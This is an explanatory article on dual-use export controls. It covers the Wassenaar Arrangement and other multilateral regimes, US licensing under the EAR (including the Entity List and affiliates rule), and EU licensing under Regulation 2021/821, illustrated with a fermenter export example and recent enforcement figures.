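# Dual-use export controls on AI and biotechnology

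## What dual-use export controls are

Dual-use export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. These items are called "dual-use" because they have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool, for example, can cut gears for a tractor or a tank. Tanks and other arms come under separate laws. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the European Union, one regulation applies to all member states, and each state's own authority issues the licences. Governments now apply these controls to advanced computer chips, AI and laboratory instruments that build DNA, and this rather technical area of trade law has become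 contested.

### Dual-use items and general-purpose technologies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The definition also covers anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them. The US definition, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is much the same but adds terrorism. However, BIS uses "dual-use" loosely to describe what it controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover any item that warrants control and that no other US agency controls exclusively.

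Taken literally, either definition covers almost everything, since armies also use lorries, laptops and concrete. The definition alone therefore does little to identify the items worth controlling. Choosing them is harder, and how to do it depends a good deal on the kind of item.

A rotor tube for a gas centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, has a civilian use because power stations need enriched fuel. But few organisations in the world have any reason to buy one, so a licensing officer can learn a great deal from an order placed by an unfamiliar trading company. By contrast, the buyers of data-centre processors include banks, hospitals, film studios, universities and armed forces, and the chips do the same arithmetic for all of them. DNA synthesizers, which build chains of DNA or RNA to order, are similar in that a laboratory working on a vaccine and one working on a weapon could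 send the manufacturer identical purchase orders.

The processor is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it across most of an economy and nobody can identify its harmful uses by examining the technology itself. DNA synthesis has a narrower market, but its harmful uses are just as hard to identify this way. Both differ from the centrifuge part only in degree, and plenty of industrial equipment, such as lasers, machine tools and sensors, falls in between.

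### Control by list and control by catch-all

Governments have two basic ways to decide which exports need a licence.

A control list describes items by technical parameters. The EU's list is Annex I of its regulation, and it has ten categories that run from nuclear materials to aerospace. The National Law Review reported in November 2026 that a rechargeable battery cell now falls on the list only if it stores more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram. An exporter can check this on the data sheet. A cell above the threshold needs an authorisation regardless of who the buyer is or what they intend to do with it.

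The thresholds need regular revision because advanced components often become ordinary. The battery threshold was 350 watt-hours per kilogram until the latest version of Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. The same revision loosened the limits on several industrial lasers and removed controls on underwater lighting systems. Thresholds can also tighten, as the one for DNA synthesizers did.

How do officials choose what to list? The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body that agrees the largest of the international lists, have published their criteria. In the compilation of guidelines that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) issued, a listed item should be a major or key element for a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members are then to consider:

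- whether countries outside the arrangement also supply it;
- whether they can control its export effectively;
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another international regime already controls it.

Under a further note, the "Sensitive List", the part of the dual-use list that members treat with more care, should not include "general commercially applied materials or components". A centrifuge part easily meets criteria like these, but a processor on sale to every data centre is a much poorer fit, even though it may well be a key element of military capability.

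A catch-all control applies to unlisted items, based on what the exporter knows, or has been told by an official, about the use or the user. Under the European version, an exporter needs a licence if the authority has informed it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for one of the prohibited uses. An exporter that has not been informed but is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also pass a law that extends the licence requirement to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. The prohibited uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that deliver them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left the EU illegally.

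The European Union limits "military use" to building the item into listed military equipment, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes it. Office printers bought by a ministry of defence, for example, are not obviously covered.

Since 2003 the Wassenaar Arrangement has had a similar understanding for unlisted items going to embargoed destinations. It also publishes 35 questions that a company can ask itself about a doubtful order. They include whether the customer seems not to understand the product, whether it has offered full payment in advance or turned down the installation and training that buyers normally want, and whether the stated end user is really a freight forwarder. These questions are sensible for a specialised machine but less revealing for a product that thousands of intermediaries routinely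 buy and resell.

End-use and end-user controls are licence requirements that depend on what an item will be used for or who will receive it. A catch-all is the broadest example, but governments can also attach such conditions to listed items.

### What counts as an export

Export controls cover much more than shipping goods across a border, because someone can pass on a design or a skill without shipping anything.

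The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, keeps US-origin items subject to American rules wherever they are. Sending one from Germany to India is therefore a "re-export" and may need an American licence. (European law uses the same word for non-EU goods leaving the EU's customs territory again.) The American rules also cover a change of use or user within a single foreign country. If a foreign university buys a controlled instrument and then sells it to an arms factory in the same country, the sale is an "in-country transfer". Whether a licence is needed for an item subject to the EAR depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

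Both the US and the EU treat electronic transfers of controlled software or technology as exports. In the EU, e-mailing controlled software or technology to someone outside the customs territory is an export, and so is making it available to that person electronically. Describing controlled technology over the telephone also counts.

The European Union also controls technical assistance, which it defines as technical support for repair, development, manufacture, testing and similar work, including training, advice and the passing on of working knowledge. A provider needs a licence to give such assistance with a listed item if the authority has said that the item may be intended for one of the prohibited uses above. A provider who already knows of such a use must report it. Exceptions include information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

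Under the American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Release can happen through a conversation or by letting someone inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

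BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Texas who explains a controlled process to an Iranian colleague on a temporary visa has therefore legally exported it to Iran. If the colleague was born in Iran but has since become a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada. The nearest European counterpart, the control on technical assistance, is narrower. Technical assistance includes help given inside the EU to a temporary visitor who lives in another country, but the licence requirement depends on a suspect use of the item, not on nationality alone.

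### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The present system grew out of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Western governments formed in 1949 to limit military-related exports to Communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) describes how officials met in Paris to agree on the technical specifications of controlled goods and to rule on exceptions. They kept three lists, for industrial goods, atomic energy and munitions, and each member wrote some version of them into its own law.

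CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its consensus rule covered individual exports, so any member could veto another member's sale of a controlled item. The United States was the most likely to do so. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with making exporting easier.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Its replacement took longer than they had hoped, largely because they disagreed about Russia. The United States did not want to admit Russia while it was selling arms to Iran, but other CoCom members did not want to start without it. In June 1995 Russia agreed to sign no new weapons contracts with Iran, and that December the negotiators reached agreement in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, the first plenary meeting, in April 1996, stalled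 because the members could not reach consensus, and it resumed in July. The new lists took effect on 1 November 1996.

The arrangement began with 33 states and now has 42, Russia and Ukraine among them. China is not a member.

The main change from CoCom was "national discretion", under which each government now decides its own licences and none can veto another's. A member may approve a sale that another member has refused, a practice called undercutting. For sensitive items, it must tell the other members within 60 days if the refusal was recent and the goods are essentially identical. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but the Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

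### The four multilateral regimes

Wassenaar is the broadest of four such groups, known as the multilateral regimes. It covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technologies, including computers and electronics. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missile technology.

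None of the four is a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page states that the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". This is partly because none of the governments that negotiated Wassenaar seems to have wanted CoCom's strong controls and American dominance. An agreed list becomes legally binding when a government puts it into domestic law, as the EU does through Annex I.

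UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to maintain controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on related materials, equipment and technology. The resolution covers only those weapons and their means of delivery, and it requires appropriate controls without providing a list of items with numerical thresholds.

The regimes draw up their lists by consensus. Unlike a CoCom member, a Wassenaar member cannot stop another member's export, but it can stop a new entry from joining the common list, as Russia has reportedly done with emerging technologies. Consensus suits a voluntary group because no government can be outvoted on what its own companies may sell, but it also means the list changes only as fast as the most reluctant member allows. Governments that want to go faster can still control an item nationally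 or together with a few others, but they have no assurance that the remaining suppliers will do the same.

### The change of aim

The post-Cold War regimes try to keep particular military capabilities out of dangerous hands. Wassenaar describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states". That wording was a compromise, because the United States had wanted to name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as targets and most other negotiators preferred a general objective.

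American policy on some technologies has since become more ambitious. The speech usually cited for this change is one that Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

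He named computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy as the families of technology that would matter most over the decade, and called them "force multipliers". He called for the largest possible lead when discussing export controls, using chips as the example, and did not propose the same treatment for every biotechnology product. He also described controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries as well as a preventative tool, citing the measures against Russia earlier that year.

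Sullivan spoke of preserving an American advantage. An export control widens that lead by holding the other side back, not by directly improving American chips. When the technology is general-purpose, the control holds back civilian industry and science along with the armed forces, which is why the change proved so contentious. When a control is meant to deny a state a particular weapon, an exporter can argue that a sale is harmless because the buyer will use the product for something else. That argument is much weaker when the aim is to slow a rival's technological progress in general.

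CoCom is a partial precedent, since it also restricted trade with a whole bloc. Unlike the members of today's regimes, CoCom's members had agreed on which bloc to restrict and could veto one another's exports to it.

Evans (2009), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, that they can control the transfer of technology between countries, and that they can define the items. General-purpose technologies make all three assumptions harder to meet, and the disputes over AI and biotechnology concern closely related questions. One is whether a rule can identify a dangerous chip, model or laboratory instrument by a technical description, and how long that description stays valid. Another is whether the controls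 keep the technology from the governments and groups they target, despite smuggling, remote access and domestic substitutes. A third is how much the controls burden researchers, exporters and allied countries.

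## How licensing works in the United States

Most exports from the United States need no licence from BIS. Exporters have to work out which ones do by answering questions about the item, the destination, the use and the buyer. BIS can fine a company that gets the answers wrong, even if it made an honest mistake.

Suppose an American company makes fermenters, the closed vessels in which laboratories and vaccine plants grow microorganisms or cells. A biological weapons programme could also use them. The company has three orders for its 50-litre model: one from a firm in Germany, one from a firm in India, and one from a Chinese firm on the Entity List, BIS's published list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements.

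### American and foreign-made items

The exporter first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR. The fermenter is, because the company makes it in the United States. Foreign-made goods are harder to assess because two sets of rules bring some of them under American jurisdiction.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and for a few sensitive items any amount is enough. Parts count as controlled only if they would need a licence for the same destination on their own.

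Suppose a German firm builds a €100,000 fermenter around a €30,000 American process control unit that is on the control list. The unit would need a licence for China, so the fermenter exceeds the limit on controlled American content and needs an American licence too. With a €20,000 unit, the fermenter would fall outside the EAR. The unit would need no licence for India, so it does not count towards the limit there, and the German firm can ignore the American rules on that sale.

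The foreign direct product rules can apply even when a product contains no American parts. They cover certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Each rule has its own conditions about the product, the destination or the buyer. One applies to sales involving certain companies on the Entity List, and another to advanced computing chips. Chip factories around the world depend on American machines and design software, so BIS can require a licence for a processor that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships to China, even if it never passes through the United States.

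### Classifying the item

Next, the exporter looks for the item on the control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. The fermenter's ECCN is 2B352. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B for test, inspection and production equipment, and 352, like other numbers in the 300s, for chemical and biological controls. The category names are only a rough guide, since some laboratory cell analysers are listed under electronics, as 3A069.

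In August 2026, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, entry 2B352 covered fermenters that meet three conditions:

- they can grow microorganisms, or live cells for producing viruses or toxins;
- they can do so without spreading aerosols;
- they have a total internal volume of 20 litres or more.

The list also covers single-use fermenters, so it includes the 50-litre model. The earlier threshold of 100 litres would have excluded it, but the Australia Group's members agreed in June 2002 to lower the threshold to 20 litres. BIS changed its entry to match, in a rule available on vLex, a legal database.

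An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as "EAR99", as most consumer goods are. EAR99 items usually need no licence unless the destination is under embargo or the use or buyer raises concerns.

### The country chart and licence exceptions

Each entry gives one or more reasons for control. Each reason refers to a column in the country chart, which has a row for nearly every country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a licence. Applications for sales with more Xs go through more reviews.

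The columns for 2B352 are CB Column 2, for chemical and biological weapons, and AT Column 1, for anti-terrorism. The anti-terrorism column does not affect these three orders. CB Column 2 has an X for every country outside the Australia Group.

Germany has long been a member of the Australia Group, and India joined on 19 January 2018. CM Trade Law's *BIS Updates EAR with Latest Australia Group (AG) Decisions* (2018) quotes the rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then deleted India's X from the column. Both countries still appear as members in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the American table of country groups. The list therefore doesn't require a licence for the German or the Indian order, and the company can ship both as "NLR" ("no license required") if no other restriction applies. China is not a member, so the Chinese order does need a licence.

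The licensing outcome for the same fermenter depends on whether the buyer's government belongs to a group whose members have agreed to control such equipment themselves.

Even where the chart shows an X, a licence exception may let the exporter ship without applying for a licence. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 item going to Chad, for which the chart shows an X. The item's entry limits the exception for low-value shipments to $5,000, but it also allows an exception for certain groups of countries, so the exporter can check whether the sale meets that exception's conditions. Entry 2B352 allows neither exception. The exceptions for temporary exports and government use, among others, do not depend on the entry, but they are little help with an ordinary sale.

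### Restricted uses and users

End-use and end-user controls apply even where the chart has no X, so the exporter still has to check what the buyer will do with the item and who the buyer is. If the company knows that the German fermenter is for a biological weapon, it needs a licence. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so the company cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

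Other controls of this type cover military uses and users in certain countries, including China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, November 2026) added another for chips going to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

The Entity List is the best-known end-user control. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organisations by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Each listing specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Many listings cover everything subject to the EAR, so even an American-made office chair needs a licence. Exporters can use licence exceptions only if the listing allows them.

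The Chinese order therefore needs a licence both because of the fermenter and because the buyer is listed, and the listing matters more in practice. An unlisted Chinese vaccine maker would also need a licence for the fermenter, but officials would judge its application on the merits, asking mainly whether the machine could make a material contribution to a weapons programme. For a listed company, officials follow the policy stated in its listing, which is often a presumption of denial.

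If the German firm later sells the fermenter to the listed Chinese company, that sale is a re-export and also needs an American licence. The same chart applies to deemed exports, so sharing the fermenter's production know-how with a colleague in Boston may require a licence if the colleague is Chinese but not if the colleague is Indian.

### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List applied only to the organisations named on it. A legally separate subsidiary could buy items that its listed parent could not, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too.

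The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions on listed owners to foreign companies in which they hold 50% or more, directly or through other companies. The stakes of all listed owners are added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company that is covered because two listed companies own 30% and 20% of it. Only ownership counts, so a listed company that holds 49% of the shares does not trigger the rule even if it appoints the whole board. Companies in the United States are exempt.

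The rule also applies to owners on the Military End-User List and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that when the owners face different restrictions, the strictest set applies, even if it comes from the owner with the smaller stake. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but doesn't know how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

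This takes much more work than checking a name against a list, because the government does not publish the affiliates' names. Each exporter has to investigate who owns its customers, and ownership records in many countries are poor.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, then on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. As Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out, BIS has not withdrawn or revised the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

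BIS justified the rule as a way to close a loophole, which has been open again for more than a year as part of a trade bargain. It's hard to say how much restricted trade has gone through it, but a control that the government can trade away is less predictable for exporters than an entry on the list.

### Who decides

BIS receives the application but shares the decision with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order sets out the procedure. BIS has nine days to make an initial check and refer the application to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

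When the departments reviewing an application disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides after hearing each side. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant-secretary-level officials, and then to a cabinet-level board. Both decide by majority vote. The last appeal is to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, although some time doesn't count towards that limit, such as time the applicant spends answering questions.

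Whether an exporter gets a license also depends on the licensing policy for that kind of sale. Officials weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. BIS can switch between these policies without changing the list, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 chip and similar processors going to China.

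An approved licence usually comes with conditions. They may limit the quantity, name the permitted users, forbid resale or require the exporter to report on deliveries. If the buyer breaks a condition, the exporter may also be held responsible.

### Approvals and delays

BIS reported granting only 16 new licences for sales to Entity List companies from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That is very few, considering that BIS added 142 entities to the list in the 2025 fiscal year alone. The figure doesn't show what share of applications BIS approved, and it may be low partly because exporters who expect a refusal often don't apply. BIS made the same assumption in its H200 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), where it predicted 100 more applications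 a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. The approval rate can therefore be high even when the policy is very restrictive.

Exporters have complained more about waiting than about refusals. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, August 2026) reported on a US China Business Council survey in which 95% of 31 American firms selling to China said they faced licence delays. Sean Stein, the council's head, said some cases had been waiting for more than a year and companies had lost billions of dollars of business. The council speaks for these exporters, and the 31 firms are not representative of all applicants. The survey is decent evidence of long delays for sales to China, but it does not give an average processing time for the whole system.

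One current and two former BIS employees attributed this to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, personally screening every application for fear of making the wrong decision. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, blamed heavy staff turnover and unclear policy after President Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025. These accounts are consistent with each other. If officials don't know whether the administration wants to sell more technology to China or less, they have no settled standard to apply, and the decisions go to the head of the agency.

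### Penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For many companies, the worse threat is a denial order, which bars them from exporting any American items.

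BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, but a few large cases account for much of the increase. Civil penalties came to about $108 million in 2025, including a single $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China. Without that penalty, the civil total would have been about $13 million, compared with $10 million in 2024.

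The same is true of 2026. Kessler told a congressional committee in July that civil penalties had already doubled. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* lists a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, which alone is more than twice the civil total for 2025. BIS is clearly willing to impose much larger fines than before, but these totals are weak evidence of how likely it is to catch an ordinary violation.

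BIS also checks on buyers. In the 2025 fiscal year it made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and all but 54 of those checks took place after the goods had shipped. Kessler said investigators had more leads than they could handle, and he asked for 370 more enforcement staff.

The agency has become less helpful to companies that want to comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reported that government-led training and outreach had slowed, and Powers (2026) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This matters because exporters do most of the classifying and screening themselves.

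### The Export Control Reform Act and section 1758

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the EAR in force under emergency powers for most of the years since. ECRA gave BIS a permanent legal basis for keeping a control list and requiring licences.

Section 1758 of the act also ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to put controls on them. Congress worried that China was acquiring important technologies before they reached any control list. At a minimum, BIS had to require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. Before imposing a control, officials had to consider whether the technology was also being developed abroad, whether the control would work, and how it would affect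 research in the United States. They also had to invite public comment, and the government had to propose the controls to the multilateral regimes.

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology. One was biotechnology, including synthetic biology and genetic engineering. Another was AI and machine learning, including computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. Read literally, the AI category would have covered much of the work of any university computer science department.

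The controls that followed were few and much narrower. In AI, the closest to an early result was a temporary control in January 2020 on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. In biotechnology, BIS added controls on software for the DNA synthesizers in entry 2B352 if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. In January 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) added controls on certain marine toxins. By then BIS had stopped classifying technologies as "emerging" or "foundational" and called them all "section 1758 technologies".

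BIS issued few controls under section 1758, partly because a control list needs parameters and a field of research such as natural language processing has none. BIS also preferred to act with other countries, and the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group had already agreed to many of these controls.

BIS could also control items more easily through ECRA's general powers, in sections 1753 and 1754, which don't require the section 1758 process. Another section of the act exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment. BIS cited those general powers rather than section 1758 when it changed the policy on H200 chips.

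## How licensing works in the European Union

The European Union has a single list of dual-use items, Annex I, but its 27 member states issue the licences. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires exporters to have a licence, called an "authorisation", to send anything on the list out of the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the list. Exporters apply to the authority of the member state where they are based, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). A licence from one member state is valid throughout the EU.

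This division follows the EU treaties, which give trade policy to the EU but leave national security to each member state. Export controls involve both, so it isn't obvious whether the EU or the member states should have final authority.

Most dual-use goods move freely between member states. The exceptions are in a shorter list, Annex IV, which includes stealth technology. A French company needs a licence to send Annex IV items even to Germany.

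### Individual, global and general authorisations

An individual authorisation lets one exporter supply one end user or consignee in a country outside the EU. A global authorisation lets one exporter send a type of item to several users or countries. Both normally last up to two years, or up to four for a large project. A company with a global authorisation usually has to run an internal compliance programme, meaning its own procedures for screening orders and customers.

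General authorisations are closer to the American licence exceptions. The regulation itself permits certain exports to certain countries, and any exporter who meets the conditions can go ahead without applying. Of the eight at EU level, EU001 is by far the most important. It covers most of Annex I for ten destinations: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The other seven cover narrower cases, such as exports after repair, telecommunications equipment and encryption. Member states can also issue their own general authorisations.

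### The fermenter again

Suppose a German company makes the same 50-litre fermenter as the American company and has orders from the United States, India and China. The EU's entry for fermenters has the same number as the US entry, 2B352, and the same 20-litre threshold, because both lists follow the Australia Group.

EU001 covers the American order. The company has to notify BAFA that it is using the authorisation and keep records, but it doesn't have to wait for a decision.

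The Indian order needs a licence unless Germany has issued a general authorisation that covers it. This is the clearest difference from the American rules, under which the order needed no licence because India belongs to the Australia Group. American officials can exempt a country for fermenters but not for other items, whereas EU001 applies one short list of trusted countries to nearly all controlled items.

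For the Chinese order, BAFA considers Germany's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that someone will divert the fermenter. The EU regulation has no counterpart to the Entity List, so the buyer's place on the American list does not by itself decide whether BAFA grants the licence. The EU does name some companies outside Russia in its sanctions against Russia's military industry, and a buyer on that list would face separate restrictions. The German company must also check the American rules if its fermenter contains enough controlled American parts.

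| Buyer | Fermenter from Germany | Fermenter from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Close ally (the US or Germany) | EU001 applies, no application | No licence |
| India | Individual or global licence | No licence |
| China, ordinary buyer | Licence, judged on its merits | Licence, judged on its merits |
| China, Entity List buyer | Licence, judged on its merits unless EU sanctions apply | Licence, often with a presumption of denial |

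American rules still apply if the Indian buyer resells the fermenter to someone in another country, but the EU regulation does not, so German officials have to rely mainly on the end-use statement that normally accompanies an individual licence. Each member state also sets its own deadline for licensing decisions.

### Unlisted items

A 15-litre fermenter is below the threshold, so the company can normally export it without a licence. The catch-all in Article 4 of the regulation still applies if BAFA has warned the company that the buyer may want the machine for a biological weapon, or if the company knows this itself.

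If the company merely suspects it, whether it needs a licence depends on the member state. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 15 states, plus two of Belgium's three regions, that require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Denmark, Italy and Sweden are among them, but Germany, France and the Netherlands are not.

Article 5 is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as those specially designed for covertly monitoring people by extracting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Software for billing or network security would not normally meet this definition. The article applies when an unlisted item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Whether an exporter must notify the authorities depends on what it finds in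 its own checks. The Commission published step-by-step guidance on these checks in October 2024.

Some surveillance items are also in Annex I. According to the European Commission's annual report on the regulation, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications for surveillance items in 2024, 233 of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. They issued 293 licences and refused 13.

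### National lists

Article 9 lets a member state control items outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. Several states have drawn up national control lists under this article. The Commission published the first compilation of these lists in October 2023 (ESU, University of Liège, 2023) and the latest in July 2026.

A national list binds exporters only in the state that adopted it. Suppose Spain lists a component that a French company also makes. Under Article 10, France can require a licence based on the Spanish entry, but only after the French authority has informed the company that the particular items may be intended for a use of concern.

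A Spanish company cannot necessarily avoid the control by shipping the component through France. Article 11 lets Spain require a licence for the transfer to France if the company or the authority knows that the component will then leave the EU without further processing.

### Brokering, transit and technical assistance

A German trader who arranges the sale of a South Korean fermenter to a buyer in Iran, without the machine entering the EU, is acting as a broker. The trader needs a licence if BAFA has informed it that the fermenter may be for one of the uses prohibited under Article 4, and must notify BAFA if it already knows of such a use. Banks, insurers and transport companies that only provide supporting services are not brokers. Fifteen states have extended the brokering rules to at least some unlisted items. The Netherlands also requires a licence to broker any of 37 chemicals to Iraq,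 whoever the buyer is.

The transit rules cover foreign goods that only pass through the EU. If an American fermenter stops in Rotterdam on its way to a suspected weapons programme, Dutch officials can prohibit the shipment or require a licence. If the company that holds the contract is outside the EU, the officials can impose the licence requirement on the carrier.

The controls on technical assistance work much like those on brokering. They do not apply to help given in the ten EU001 destinations or to residents of those destinations, so a German engineer can train the American buyer's staff without a licence but may need one to train the Chinese buyer's staff.

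### Approvals and denials

The latest figures are for 2024, before the EU began adding items outside the multilateral regimes. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade, up from €71 billion in 2023 and equal to 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. Global authorisations covered €36.5 billion, individual ones €24 billion and EU general authorisations €9 billion, although most transactions used the EU general authorisations.

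Member states reported 487 denials, worth €0.2 billion, and 18,549 individual licences, or about 38 licences for every denial. Outright refusal is therefore rare, though the Commission's figure of 0.01% makes it look rarer than it is, because it compares denials with all exports from the EU, most of which never need a licence. The figures don't show how many companies gave up on a sale because they expected a refusal.

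China was the largest destination for individual authorisations, at €9.6 billion, or 36% of their value. This is partly because exports to China, unlike those to the United States, cannot use EU001. But it also shows that European governments are licensing a large trade with China.

When one member state refuses a licence, it notifies the others. If another state then receives a similar application for the same buyer, it must consult the first, which has 10 working days to say whether it considers the transactions essentially identical. The second state can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission. This is a stronger check than Wassenaar's rule on undercutting.

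### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Commission updates Annex I by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers delegated by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either body can block the act within two months, and can extend that period by another two. Changes to Annex I must also conform to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the multilateral regimes or under treaties.

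For years the list therefore followed the regimes closely, and a country that blocked a new entry at Wassenaar also kept it off the EU list. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* states that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Commission, more cautiously, referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The Commission's 2026 update still included changes that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2025, so the difficulty seems to be with new controls on advanced technology.

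The EU's sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything in Annex I, with some exceptions. Because Annex I is based on lists agreed in the international export control regimes, Russia's vote in one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, influenced the scope of the ban. The EU could still use a separate sanctions list to ban other goods.

In its White Paper of 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed adding blocked items to Annex I anyway. It also called for:

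- a senior-level forum in which governments would coordinate export control policy;
- a way to coordinate new national lists;
- an early evaluation of the regulation.

### The 500 series

The Commission added the blocked items without changing the regulation. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites these commitments as grounds for the new entries. This is a fairly generous reading of the legal power, because Wassenaar's 42 members had not adopted the controls as a group. The Commission in effect relied on agreement among the EU's 27 governments instead.

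The new entries are numbered in the 500s, such as 4A506 for quantum computers, to distinguish them from entries agreed in the regimes. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, the 2025 update also added advanced chips, cryogenic cooling systems, certain metal powders and equipment for making semiconductors. It adds that the United States had already introduced many of the update's controls.

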